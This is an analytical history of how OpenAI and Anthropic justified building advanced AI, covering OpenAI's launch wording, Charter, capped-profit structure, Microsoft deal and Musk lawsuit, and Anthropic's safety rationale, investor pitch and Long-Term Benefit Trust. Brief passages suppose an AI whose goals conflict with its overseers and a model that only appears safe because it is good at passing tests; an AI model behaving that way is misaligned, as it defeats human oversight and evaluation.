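The launch post's sentence about spreading AI survives in two wordings. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the post on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, in a copy from June 2026, the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely".

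OpenAI's wording appeared both with and without "safely" in December 2015, which counts against the idea that the company quietly removed the word as it became a business. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, which quotes OpenAI's website, both include "safely" and date from 12 December. The shorter wording appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, dated 11 December, and in another early news report, Technology Decisions' *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation*. A blogger criticising OpenAI also quoted it on 17 December.

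Both versions were therefore in circulation within a week of the launch, when OpenAI had no product and no investors. OpenAI probably either changed the sentence almost at once or sent out two texts, since several writers are unlikely to have independently cut the same phrase. "Safely" is in neither of the drafts from 8 December, so someone added it in the three days before the launch and someone later removed it. The emails don't explain either change.

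The word still matters to the argument, because it meant OpenAI would spread AI only as far as was safe. The rest of the sentence gives no reason to hold anything back.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) illustrated this point with a parable. A country's elites fear that one power will monopolise atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building a bomb. A bomb that fails usually blows up the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. If AI goes badly wrong when its makers are careless, giving it to more people increases the number of careless makers.

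Someone forwarded the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, and he passed it to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour. He explained that the concern was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

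Sutskever's reasoning was respectable, and it answered the critic better than the launch post did, but the public heard something different. According to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". The founders did not hide their view entirely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, saying that giving research away was best in the short term and might not be later. On a mission page from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI told readers to expect formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns. An attentive reader could have learned that openness was provisional, but not that one motive for it was hiring. When OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email in the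 main text of its 2024 reply to Musk, it left out the parenthesis that gave this motive.

Brockman's draft for Wired also contains the best early defence of spreading AI. If many AI agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This argument works for threats that a majority can contain, but not for an accident that no one can contain. It also assumes that defending is roughly as easy as attacking, which is not true of atomic bombs or engineered viruses. Brockman did not claim to have all the answers, and said that OpenAI's job was to look for them.

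Meanwhile, OpenAI changed what it promised to share. In a June 2016 post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Six months earlier, it had promised to distribute AI itself. A company can distribute AI's benefits without sharing the AI itself, and it can charge for access. OpenAI's later conduct fits the 2016 wording much better than the 2015 wording.

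### The price of AGI

In 2017 the founders decided that they had badly underestimated the cost. Sutskever explained why in two emails that summer. Until recently, a large group of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, had only let a laboratory run more experiments at once. A university could keep up, because many small experiments were not much better than a few. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of GPUs work together on one very large experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times bigger.

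He thought that the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades and had only needed faster computers. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. He wrote that with the money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He also predicted that AI should completely solve robotics within three years, which did not happen. He was right about the trend in computing, though, and his estimate of what the money would buy was central to the resource argument from then on.

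All of OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, now favoured a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that they could not accept these terms. They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk told them to leave and start something of their own or carry on as a nonprofit, and stopped his funding until they committed themselves.

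It is the frankest document in the archive. Its two writers noticed that money had distorted their judgement about who should control AGI, even though they were not yet rich and believed in the mission. They called this a mistake and corrected it, but relying on two people to notice their own motives is a weak safeguard.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and soon afterwards he endorsed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, his car company. The proposal came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then worked for Tesla. Karpathy also argued against openness, saying that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but went on publishing, Google would copy its advances and use them at greater scale, so OpenAI would be helping Google "for free". Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI. He wrote that its "biggest tool is the moral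 high ground", and that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep that advantage, because its duty was to humanity. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. Musk left the board that February.

On 25 March an adviser told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times the stake. Eight days later Altman sent Musk a draft charter.

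### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. Its opening clause gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build such an AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The draft that Altman sent to Musk defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable creative work. The published text drops "creative", which sets a higher bar because a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work, creative or not. The mission also no longer includes the word "evenly". An AGI that made everyone slightly better off and a few people immensely powerful could therefore satisfy it, so the next clause is needed to rule that out.

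Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This restores the concern about concentrated power that the founders had cut from the launch post, but leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as undue.

The same part of the Charter contains its most unusual promise, that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, such as a trustee owes to a beneficiary, who can normally ask a court to enforce it. Humanity as a whole can't go to court, and people disagree about what is in its interest, so the phrase has the prestige of a legal duty without the usual means of enforcement. OpenAI also expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise,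 rather than avoid, the conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Altman was already designing an investment for large corporations, which would bring both the money and such conflicts.

In the clause on long-term safety, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage others to adopt it. It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it, so that the two do not neglect safety in a late race. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

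No other frontier AI company had made a promise like this, and it follows directly from Brockman's remark that winning is worthless if everyone dies. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether it took safety seriously, and how close it was. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to trigger the clause, but OpenAI's founders were unlikely to accept it as value-aligned because they privately suspected its leader of wanting a dictatorship.

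The "Technical leadership" clause works against this promise. It commits OpenAI to the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, but a laboratory that keeps up with the leaders adds to the race that OpenAI has promised to leave at the last moment. OpenAI could answer that its withdrawal would matter only if it were near the front. That may be true, but it means that the promise does not restrain OpenAI until AGI is about two years away.

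In the last clause, on cooperation, OpenAI says it will work with other research and policy institutions and provide "public goods" that help society on the way to AGI. In 2018 this meant publishing most of its research. OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing later, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter thus made official what Sutskever had told Musk privately in 2016, but it cites safety and security as reasons for secrecy and omits Karpathy's concern that rivals would copy the work.

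Altman received Musk's verdict on the draft within an hour: "Sounds fine".

In April 2018 the Charter was a public statement that OpenAI's board could apply, ignore or rewrite. The law protected OpenAI's broader charitable purpose. Under a California statute, the state's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and makes sure that they comply with their founding documents, as set out in an agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, described them as OpenAI's primary regulators, with the power to protect its charitable purpose on behalf of the public. They could act if OpenAI stopped serving the public altogether, but would find it much harder to sue over a failure to assist a competitor. For most of the Charter, the only sanctions were that employees could resign and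 journalists could point out a breach.

### Holding back GPT-2

The publishing clause had its first real test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from about eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news, spam and messages in other people's names, so it released only a much smaller version. It cited the Charter's warning that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

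Many researchers were annoyed. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others objected that academics could not study or defend against a model they didn't have, while any well-funded group could build its own. OpenAI replied that it was running an experiment in responsible publication, and that a delay would give people time to look for misuse and prepare for it. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two researchers from Brown University had already published a model about the same size as the full one.

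The outcome does not settle who was right. GPT-2 may have been harmless all along, or the delay may have helped, and nobody could observe what would have happened without it. The Brown model shows that withholding a model delays others by months at most when they can repeat the work cheaply. The episode mattered more as a precedent. Staged release was the forerunner of iterative deployment, the policy of letting society adapt to each AI system before the next one. It also established that OpenAI could withhold its best model for safety reasons. A model that is risky to publish may also be valuable to own, so an outsider cannot easily tell which reason led a company to withhold it.

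### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that would employ most of its staff and take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) reasoned that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and talented people. It wanted to raise capital while still serving its mission, and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it created a new one.

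OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit" and capped returns for both investors and employees. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the original nonprofit.

| What a $10 million stake would earn without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
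| $100 million (10 times) | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI succeeds on a scale that very few companies have reached. Becoming a very successful software company would not be enough. To earn 100 times the stake in ten years, an investment has to grow by about 58% every year. Under the 50-times limit that Altman had considered a year earlier, the same investor's return would have been capped at $500 million. OpenAI said that it expected to lower the multiple in later rounds, and that if it succeeded it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. If that is right, nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit, and the cap would be generous to humanity. But the nonprofit would still have to distribute that money,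 and OpenAI did not explain how it would do so.

Besides capping returns, OpenAI gave the nonprofit's board control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. This rule mattered from the start because the charitable foundation of one board member, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, was among the first investors. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

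That last provision gave the Charter more legal weight than it had as a statement on a website. Not For Private Gain, which compared the structure with OpenAI's later plans, pointed out that the directors' duty to put the charitable mission first was legally enforceable because it was in the commercial company's operating agreement. Critics regard the move to a capped-profit company as the betrayal of OpenAI's founding promise, but it also wrote part of that promise into contracts. The contracts stopped investors and employees from putting their financial stakes ahead of the mission, but they left the nonprofit's board in control of the company, so the mission still depended on the board's judgement.

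Five days before the announcement, Altman sent Musk a draft that differs from the published post. In the draft, OpenAI's leaders admitted that they had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit and had been "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". They cut this admission and added a warning that they might change the structure "as the world changes", which they did when they abandoned the cap in 2025. They also said more about the benefits of AGI, because OpenAI was now asking for billions of dollars and needed to explain what the money was for. The draft dwells on the dangers of AGI, and the only benefit it promises is a share of the returns. In the published post, they wrote that AGI would help with "planetary-scale problems" and improve health care, education and science.

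In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman defended the arrangement by saying he "saw no alternative" given the capital OpenAI needed. The record partly supports him, since nobody had been offering to donate billions. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. One potential donor had hinted at more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. By January 2018, Brockman was reporting that people wanted to donate but had a "very large appetite" to invest.

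But OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to be at the cutting edge. A laboratory that studied the safety of other companies' systems could have done a great deal with $100 million and would not have needed investors. OpenAI had ruled this out in its Charter, arguing in a single sentence that it had to be at the cutting edge to address AGI's impact on society effectively. Whether the capped-profit company was necessary depends on whether that claim is true.

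### Microsoft

OpenAI had dealt with Microsoft before. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and OpenAI accepted the offer only after Microsoft dropped them. Musk wanted either side to be able to end the deal at any time.

The relationship that began in July 2019 was much closer. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing. OpenAI explained that building a product was the obvious way to pay its bills but would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI" technology for Microsoft to sell. The deal excluded AGI itself.

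In December 2018, Altman told Musk of a plan to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. When he sent Musk the draft announcement in March, he mentioned that he was already discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment", without naming the investor. In the published post, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. The draft had made an exception for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". OpenAI deleted the exception before publication, and four months later announced a licensing deal. It may have cut the phrase for brevity, but the post still gave readers a stricter picture of OpenAI's plans than its leaders had.

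### Musk's charge and OpenAI's answer

In October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, Musk told Altman that he had provided almost all the early funding and said, "This is a bait and switch." Altman agreed that it felt bad. He replied that he had no shares, that OpenAI had offered Musk some, and that the capped-profit structure was the only way he could see to raise the money and still "give the AGI to humanity". The board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

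Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. His lawyers argued, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft while still professing to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI replied by publishing emails, including Musk's "Yup" to Sutskever's message about not sharing the science. In a later post with a timeline, OpenAI (2024) showed that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure before the launch, agreed to a for-profit in 2017 and even registered a company for it. As evidence that it was distributing the benefits, OpenAI said that hundreds of millions of people were using a free version of its AI. That is a broad benefit, but it differs from the publication and shared patents OpenAI set out in 2015.

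The emails undermine Musk's claim that OpenAI deceived him. They are less useful as a defence of OpenAI, because a promise to the public still holds when one of the people who made it privately stops believing in it. The recruits who accepted lower pay, the smaller donors and the taxpayers who subsidise charities had not seen the emails.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and the jury accepted OpenAI's argument that this time had run out. Musk said he would appeal.

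## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2021 to 2023: warning of extinction while building

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it had become too commercial. Fortune reported that they worried about its emphasis on products. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, 'industrial capture' is nigh* traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In 2021 they started Anthropic, which described itself as a safety laboratory. Within three years it had its own chatbot, money from Google and a promise of up to $4 billion from Amazon. In the same period, leaders of both companies published long explanations of why people who feared AI should build it.

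### Safety first, benefit second

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Dario Amodei said its goal was to do research that would make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable", and then to deploy them "in a way that benefits people". The announcement makes no other promise of benefit. The rest is about research to make large models more reliable and more responsive to human feedback, and to make their internal workings easier to understand. Anthropic began with the problems of AI systems, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI had launched by describing what AI could do for the world and said little about its dangers.

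Anthropic had less need to advertise the benefits of AI because some of its investors were already funding work on the risks. They included Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the investment, and Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed as one of five governors of OpenAI's technology. Even so, Anthropic did not mention catastrophe, and a reader in 2021 could have taken "safety" to mean that the product would work properly.

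Benefit has a much larger place in Anthropic's legal purpose. Both versions of the clause that Willison compared commit the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", at first for humanity's improvement and later for its long-term benefit. "Responsibly" is the only word in the clause about safety. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, but Anthropic's clause commits it to developing AI itself. If Anthropic stopped building AI and campaigned against it instead, it would be hard to say that it was still serving its stated purpose.

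Anthropic described its purpose differently to investors. When it raised $580 million in 2022, it said the money would help it "explore and improve the safety properties" of large models. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt amid accusations of fraud, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's 2023 funding announcement quoted a new board member from the investment firm Spark Capital, who described the mission as building "reliable and honest AI systems" and did not mention humanity.

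### Why a safety company should build what it fears

Anthropic set out its reasoning in full on 8 March 2023 in *Core views on AI safety*. The document was the most careful case that any of the three companies had yet made for being one of the companies that build AI.

The argument starts with Anthropic's forecast that, within five years, the largest AI models would be trained with about 1,000 times more computing power than those of 2023. That computing power had been growing about tenfold every year. OpenAI had used about 250 times more for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used 50 times more than GPT-3. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model would improve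 if they made it larger and trained it on more data.

Anthropic admitted that nearly everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been "wrong, often laughably so", and that its staff might be biased. It still tended to think that its picture of rapid progress was more likely than not to be right. In a footnote it claimed, more cautiously, that the evidence supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. Even a 10% chance of something so large is a good reason to study how to make it safe, but neither estimate is by itself a reason to help build it.

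Anthropic then argued that nobody knew how to make such systems safe. People checking the work of an AI more capable than themselves would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and if the AI's goals conflicted with theirs, the consequences could be dire. It also warned that rapid progress would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, and might start races in which companies or governments released systems they had no reason to trust.

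The argument so far could also support a ban. Anthropic justified building by arguing that safety research needs large models. It wrote that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's technique of training a model to correct its own answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers have to find out whether their methods still work as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on large models will convince anyone. In its view, paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need a model in-house to look inside it or retrain it.

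This is Legg's "chicken and egg" point from 2011 with better reasons behind it, some of them strong. It is hard to see how anyone could test whether a safety method still works on larger models without building larger models. But the claim fits some research much better than the rest. Anthropic's largest research bet was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts, and its successes with language models had so far been on small ones. Researchers can also work on the largest models without founding another company to make them, as safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did. Anthropic answered that the work needed an institution that could both handle large models and "prioritize safety". That implies that existing institutions did not prioritize safety, though Anthropic did not accuse them of this.

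Anthropic wrote that its safety research must not hasten the release of dangerous technology, but that it also could not be so cautious that careful researchers only ever worked with outdated systems. It therefore generally did not publish work that made models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is the best evidence from this period that its caution was real. OpenAI became famous by releasing ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. But the restraint lasted only while Claude was ahead of public systems. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best of those systems had narrowed.

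In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the post, Matuschak called it "awfully unpersuasive". He mainly objected that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. Its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, he argued, and if the company was claiming they would resist, it needed to explain how. He added that it had not explained why other laboratories would take up its safety work, or how they would react to a new competitor. Whether Anthropic lowers or raises the total risk depends on the answers. The post offers little more on incentives than an assurance that these concerns were central to the company's decisions.

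### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three possibilities and a role for itself in each.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely good enough, and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely | Help useful AI arrive sooner, reduce present harms, and perhaps help governments deal with upheavals in jobs and power |
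| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them to others |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control, or give values to, a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety techniques do not work, and sound the alarm so that the world can prevent dangerous AI |

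Anthropic thought the right course might be to work on safety while "halting AI progress in the meantime" if the truth was nearly as bad as the pessimistic scenario. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, and did not estimate how likely that scenario was.

It is hard to know which scenario is the real one. Anthropic pointed out that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems already existed. A model that behaves well in every test might be safe or just good at passing tests. Anthropic therefore said that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

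Taken strictly, that rule would forbid anyone to build very advanced AI until somebody had shown that it could be safe, because Anthropic concluded that in the pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy" such systems. Anthropic could fairly reply that nothing in 2023 was that advanced, and it wrote that current systems were not an imminent concern. The rule would then apply only at some higher level of ability, which Anthropic did not specify in the post. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to going past a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy that September and rewrote it in 2026.

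Sounding the alarm would also be harder than it seems. Anthropic would have to announce that the technology it sold could not be made safe when its investors had the most to lose, and its competitors would dispute the evidence.

### What Anthropic told investors

A month after the post, journalists obtained a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised a report on it by the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion developing "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than any then in existence. Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to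 catch up in subsequent cycles".

This is a version of the resource argument that OpenAI had used in 2019, with a deadline added. Companies often tell investors that the winner will take everything, and a sales document is weaker evidence of what a company believes than an essay is. The two texts are also compatible, because if a few companies are about to gain a permanent lead, it matters a great deal that one of them is careful.

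But Anthropic described the race differently to the public and to investors. In March it told the public that it had to avoid falling far behind the frontier, and it listed competitive races among the dangers. In its pitch to investors, it presented the race as the reason to invest. Its prediction that the leaders would soon be beyond reach gives Anthropic, and everyone else who hears it, a strong motive to hurry. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes to improve its competitors by example, because the example would matter only to the few companies already in front.

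VentureBeat wrote that the news might "come as a shock" to people who still saw Anthropic as a safety company, but added that Amodei had talked about commercial opportunities from the beginning. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said around this time that the company was open with investors about its priorities and might not be right for anyone who cared only about returns. That September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Google had already invested $300 million for a stake of about 10%, according to Fortune (2023).

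### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Days before the Amazon deal, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* addressed who should decide on everyone else's behalf. It explained the problem in terms of externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with an AI company, even though AI might harm or help them enormously. Under company law, only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them.

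Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation but admitted this did not solve the problem, because the status does not make directors answer to the public if they put profits first.

The Trust is an attempt to supply that pressure. Its five members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years and gave them the right to advance notice of certain major decisions. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI safety, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research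 institute.

This was a large improvement on DeepMind's Ethics Board because Anthropic published the trustees' names and most of the rules, but it still gives the public no role. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but people who own no shares cannot. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the required majority would grow as the Trust's power did, but neither it nor its lawyers gave the figure.

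Anthropic also said that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy", because public benefit and commercial success usually went together. It reasoned that safety research needed frontier models, which cost money, and that it could influence other developers only if it was a serious competitor. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialisation. In *Core views* Anthropic had made the much weaker argument that it should stay near the frontier.

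Later appointments included people from outside AI safety. Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and later Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

### Altman's plan for AGI

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had already released a chatbot, ChatGPT, by early 2023 and was getting a great deal of public attention. It needed to explain why it should be trusted with something far more powerful. Altman gave his answer on 24 February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

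Altman wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity" that would help everyone with almost any intellectual task and so multiply people's own ingenuity. Hassabis had imagined AI scientists who would solve problems that people could not. Altman's picture is closer to OpenAI's launch post of 2015, in which AI was to be an extension of individual human wills, and it is attractive because people remain in charge. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of his post, in which he defined AGI as generally smarter than humans and thought it might speed up its own development, because such a system might not need people to direct it.

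Most of the post is about how to get there. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman argued that this would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write laws while the stakes were still fairly low. It would also avoid leaving the world with only "one shot to get it right". He admitted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which supports learning by doing. He said OpenAI would change course if releases started to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race".

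ChatGPT was arguably doing that already. After its release, a Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email, quoted by VentureBeat, that in such moments the first company with a product wins in the long run "just because they got started first". In January Hassabis had told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and DeepMind was still holding back a chatbot called Sparrow. One company's gradual releases can make others rush. Altman did not explain how OpenAI would recognise an unsafe race.

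In a note to the post, Altman gave a reason why reaching AGI soon might be safe. He wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late and then improve slowly or quickly. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow take-off, meaning that AGI comes soon and then improves gradually. They thought that developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon, and that there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could let AI leap ahead once someone found the right method. A slow take-off would then leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment and for society to adjust.

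Altman's argument for short timelines, which is the part that justifies OpenAI's conduct, is much weaker than his argument for a slow take-off, which few people would dispute. He gave no reason why coordination should be easier if AGI came soon. The overhang argument assumes that AI developers were already using most of the computing power they could get. Two weeks later, Anthropic estimated that the computing power behind the largest models could grow a thousandfold in five years, so there was a great deal left to use. Altman also left out that a later AGI would give safety researchers more years to prepare. Nor can a company simply choose both short timelines and a slow take-off, because developers who reach AGI early by racing will probably still be racing afterwards, when OpenAI wants them to go slowly.

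Altman also reinterpreted some of OpenAI's earlier promises. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the cap on investors' returns as a way of raising capital while serving its mission. He now described it as a safety measure, saying it removed the incentive to make money "without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Below the cap, though, investors had the same incentive to make money as anyone else. The Charter had promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival and help its project. Altman summarised this more weakly, as a promise about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" late in AGI development. But he went further than the Charter in wanting the "governance of AGI" to be widely shared, as well as its benefits.

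His account of OpenAI's openness does not match the founders' emails. In another note he wrote that OpenAI had originally thought it should release everything and later decided this was wrong. But Sutskever had told Musk and his colleagues in January 2016, less than a month after the launch, that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI.

Scott Alexander, the blogger whose 2015 parable had compared open AI to handing out bombs, reviewed the plan in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten). He asked readers to imagine an excellent statement on climate change from ExxonMobil, saying that it has consulted the leading environmentalists and will do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. Altman had thanked a co-founder of Anthropic and several prominent researchers on AI risk for reading his drafts. Alexander called the statement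 "very good" in an extract published by RealClearBooks (*OpenAI's 'Planning For AGI And Beyond'*, 2023), but complained that OpenAI neither apologised for behaving like a normal AI company nor planned to stop.

The criticism is fair about when the promises would take effect. Altman wrote that OpenAI would treat the risks "as if these risks are existential", but he left the strictest measures he discussed, such as outside review before training a model and limits on the growth of computing power, to "some point" in the future. He did not defer independent audits before release, and he promised more detail on them later that year.

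### "Something like a global surveillance regime"

Three months later, on 22 May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about what would come after AGI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. They also wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict releases. Finally, they said the world needed a technical method for making superintelligence safe, which nobody had.

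These are substantial limits for a company to propose for itself, although OpenAI would not have to accept them until governments or its competitors did. It wanted them to apply only above a high threshold. It thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies and did not need licences or audits, so its proposal would have placed no new burden on the product it was selling.

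The founders then gave two reasons for building the technology at all. One was that it would lead to a much better world, and they cited early examples in education, creative work and personal productivity. These examples came from the ordinary systems that OpenAI had just asked regulators to leave alone, so people could keep all of these benefits without anyone building superintelligence.

The other reason was that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Because the benefits were so attractive, the cost of building was falling every year and the number of builders was growing, stopping would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. They concluded, "So we have to get it right."

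This is a better argument for AI's inevitability than the one Altman sent Musk in 2015, because it gives a reason why stopping is hard. It is strongest against a permanent ban. If the cost keeps falling, a project that now needs a vast data centre might one day fit in a single room, and enforcing a ban would then mean monitoring a very large number of sites.

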